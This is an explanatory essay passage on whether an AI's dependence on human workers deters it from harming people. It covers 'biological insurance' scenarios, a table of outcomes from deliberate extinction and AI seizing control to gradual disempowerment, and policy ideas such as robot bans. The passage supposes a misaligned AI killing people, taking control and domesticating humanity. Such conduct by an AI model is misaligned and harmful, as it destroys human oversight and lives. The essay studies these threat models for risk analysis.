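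Some people have suggested that an AI might keep humanity as insurance. *Living with AGI*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes a scenario called Eden 2.0 in which people survive as caretakers of a superintelligence. People and machines are vulnerable to different disasters. A solar storm could damage power grids and electronics without harming human bodies, and a plague wouldn't infect robots. If each kind of disaster had an independent 2% chance of happening in a given century, the chance of both happening in that century would be 0.04%. If a disaster disabled the machines, surviving caretakers could start repairs.

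*What would power-seeking misaligned AGI actually do?* also suggests that an AI that doesn't need people now might spare them because it thinks they could be useful later. Its examples from nature include wolves that tolerate baboons and people who keep bees.

Keeping people as insurance is useful only if they can do the repairs. A few thousand people in a reserve could keep the human species alive, but they probably couldn't restart a chip plant unless they practised the skills for generations. An AI might use fewer resources by storing spare robots, switched off, in a well-shielded vault. Even if it kept people, it would have no reason to keep eight billion of them or to let them run their own lives. *Living with AGI* says as much, and describes people's role in the scenario as "tightly managed pets or biological insurance". *What would power-seeking misaligned AGI actually do?* also says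 that some versions of its proposal would probably resemble domestication.

### Extinction, loss of control and collapse

Lee was asked whether computers would destroy the human race, but people also worry about other outcomes. A contributor to Imagining the Digital Future's *Mitigating the risk of extinction ought to be an overriding priority* (2026) thinks humanity could lose all its power and die out, either quickly after an AI goes rogue or more gradually. A machine's dependence on people would affect these outcomes differently.

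| Outcome | Effect of AI's dependence on people |
|---|---|
| An AI with long-term goals deliberately kills everyone | Strong deterrent, until the AI can manage without people or has more to fear from leaving them alive |
| An AI deliberately kills many people but keeps the workers it needs | Weak deterrent, which fades as it needs fewer workers |
| AI takes control and people go on working | Little protection, except that workers can refuse to work if they act together |
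| People gradually lose influence as machines replace them | Protects people at first, but the process consists of losing that protection |
| A faulty or misused AI causes a disaster | None, although the AI may stop working afterwards |

Disasters in the last row don't require a superintelligence. Richards and colleagues give the example of the doomsday machine in the film *Dr. Strangelove*, a simple program that sets off bombs under fixed conditions. The prospect of losing its maintenance crew can't deter such a machine, because it doesn't consider consequences. They also mention that the spread of plants, which have no goals, may have helped cause a mass extinction in the Late Devonian period, more than 350 million years ago, by changing the atmosphere.

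Mutual dependence can make an accidental collapse worse. Suppose AI systems manage a power grid and people repair it. If a software fault stops the AI, people may no longer know how to run the grid by hand, and without power they can't easily get the AI working again. Needing each other gives both sides a reason to prevent the fault, but it also means that a failure on either side can cause both to fail.

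If dependence offers some protection, people could try to preserve it. A reader of Understanding AI proposed banning humanoid robots, and other robots that could do physical work only people can do now, partly so that "the computers still need us to maintain them". The reader also hoped a ban would protect jobs, and recognised that some countries might develop the robots anyway.

Such a ban would be easier to enforce than a ban on dangerous reasoning by an AI, since robot factories are large and visible. But it would have to cover specialised machines as well as humanoids, and it would mean giving up robots that could do dangerous jobs in mines or care for old people. It would also do little to stop an AI from gaining power by paying people. A narrower rule might require people to keep doing a few essential jobs, such as restarting power stations, and to practise them regularly. That would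 sacrifice much less, and it would leave people with skills they would need after an accident, even if no AI meant them harm.
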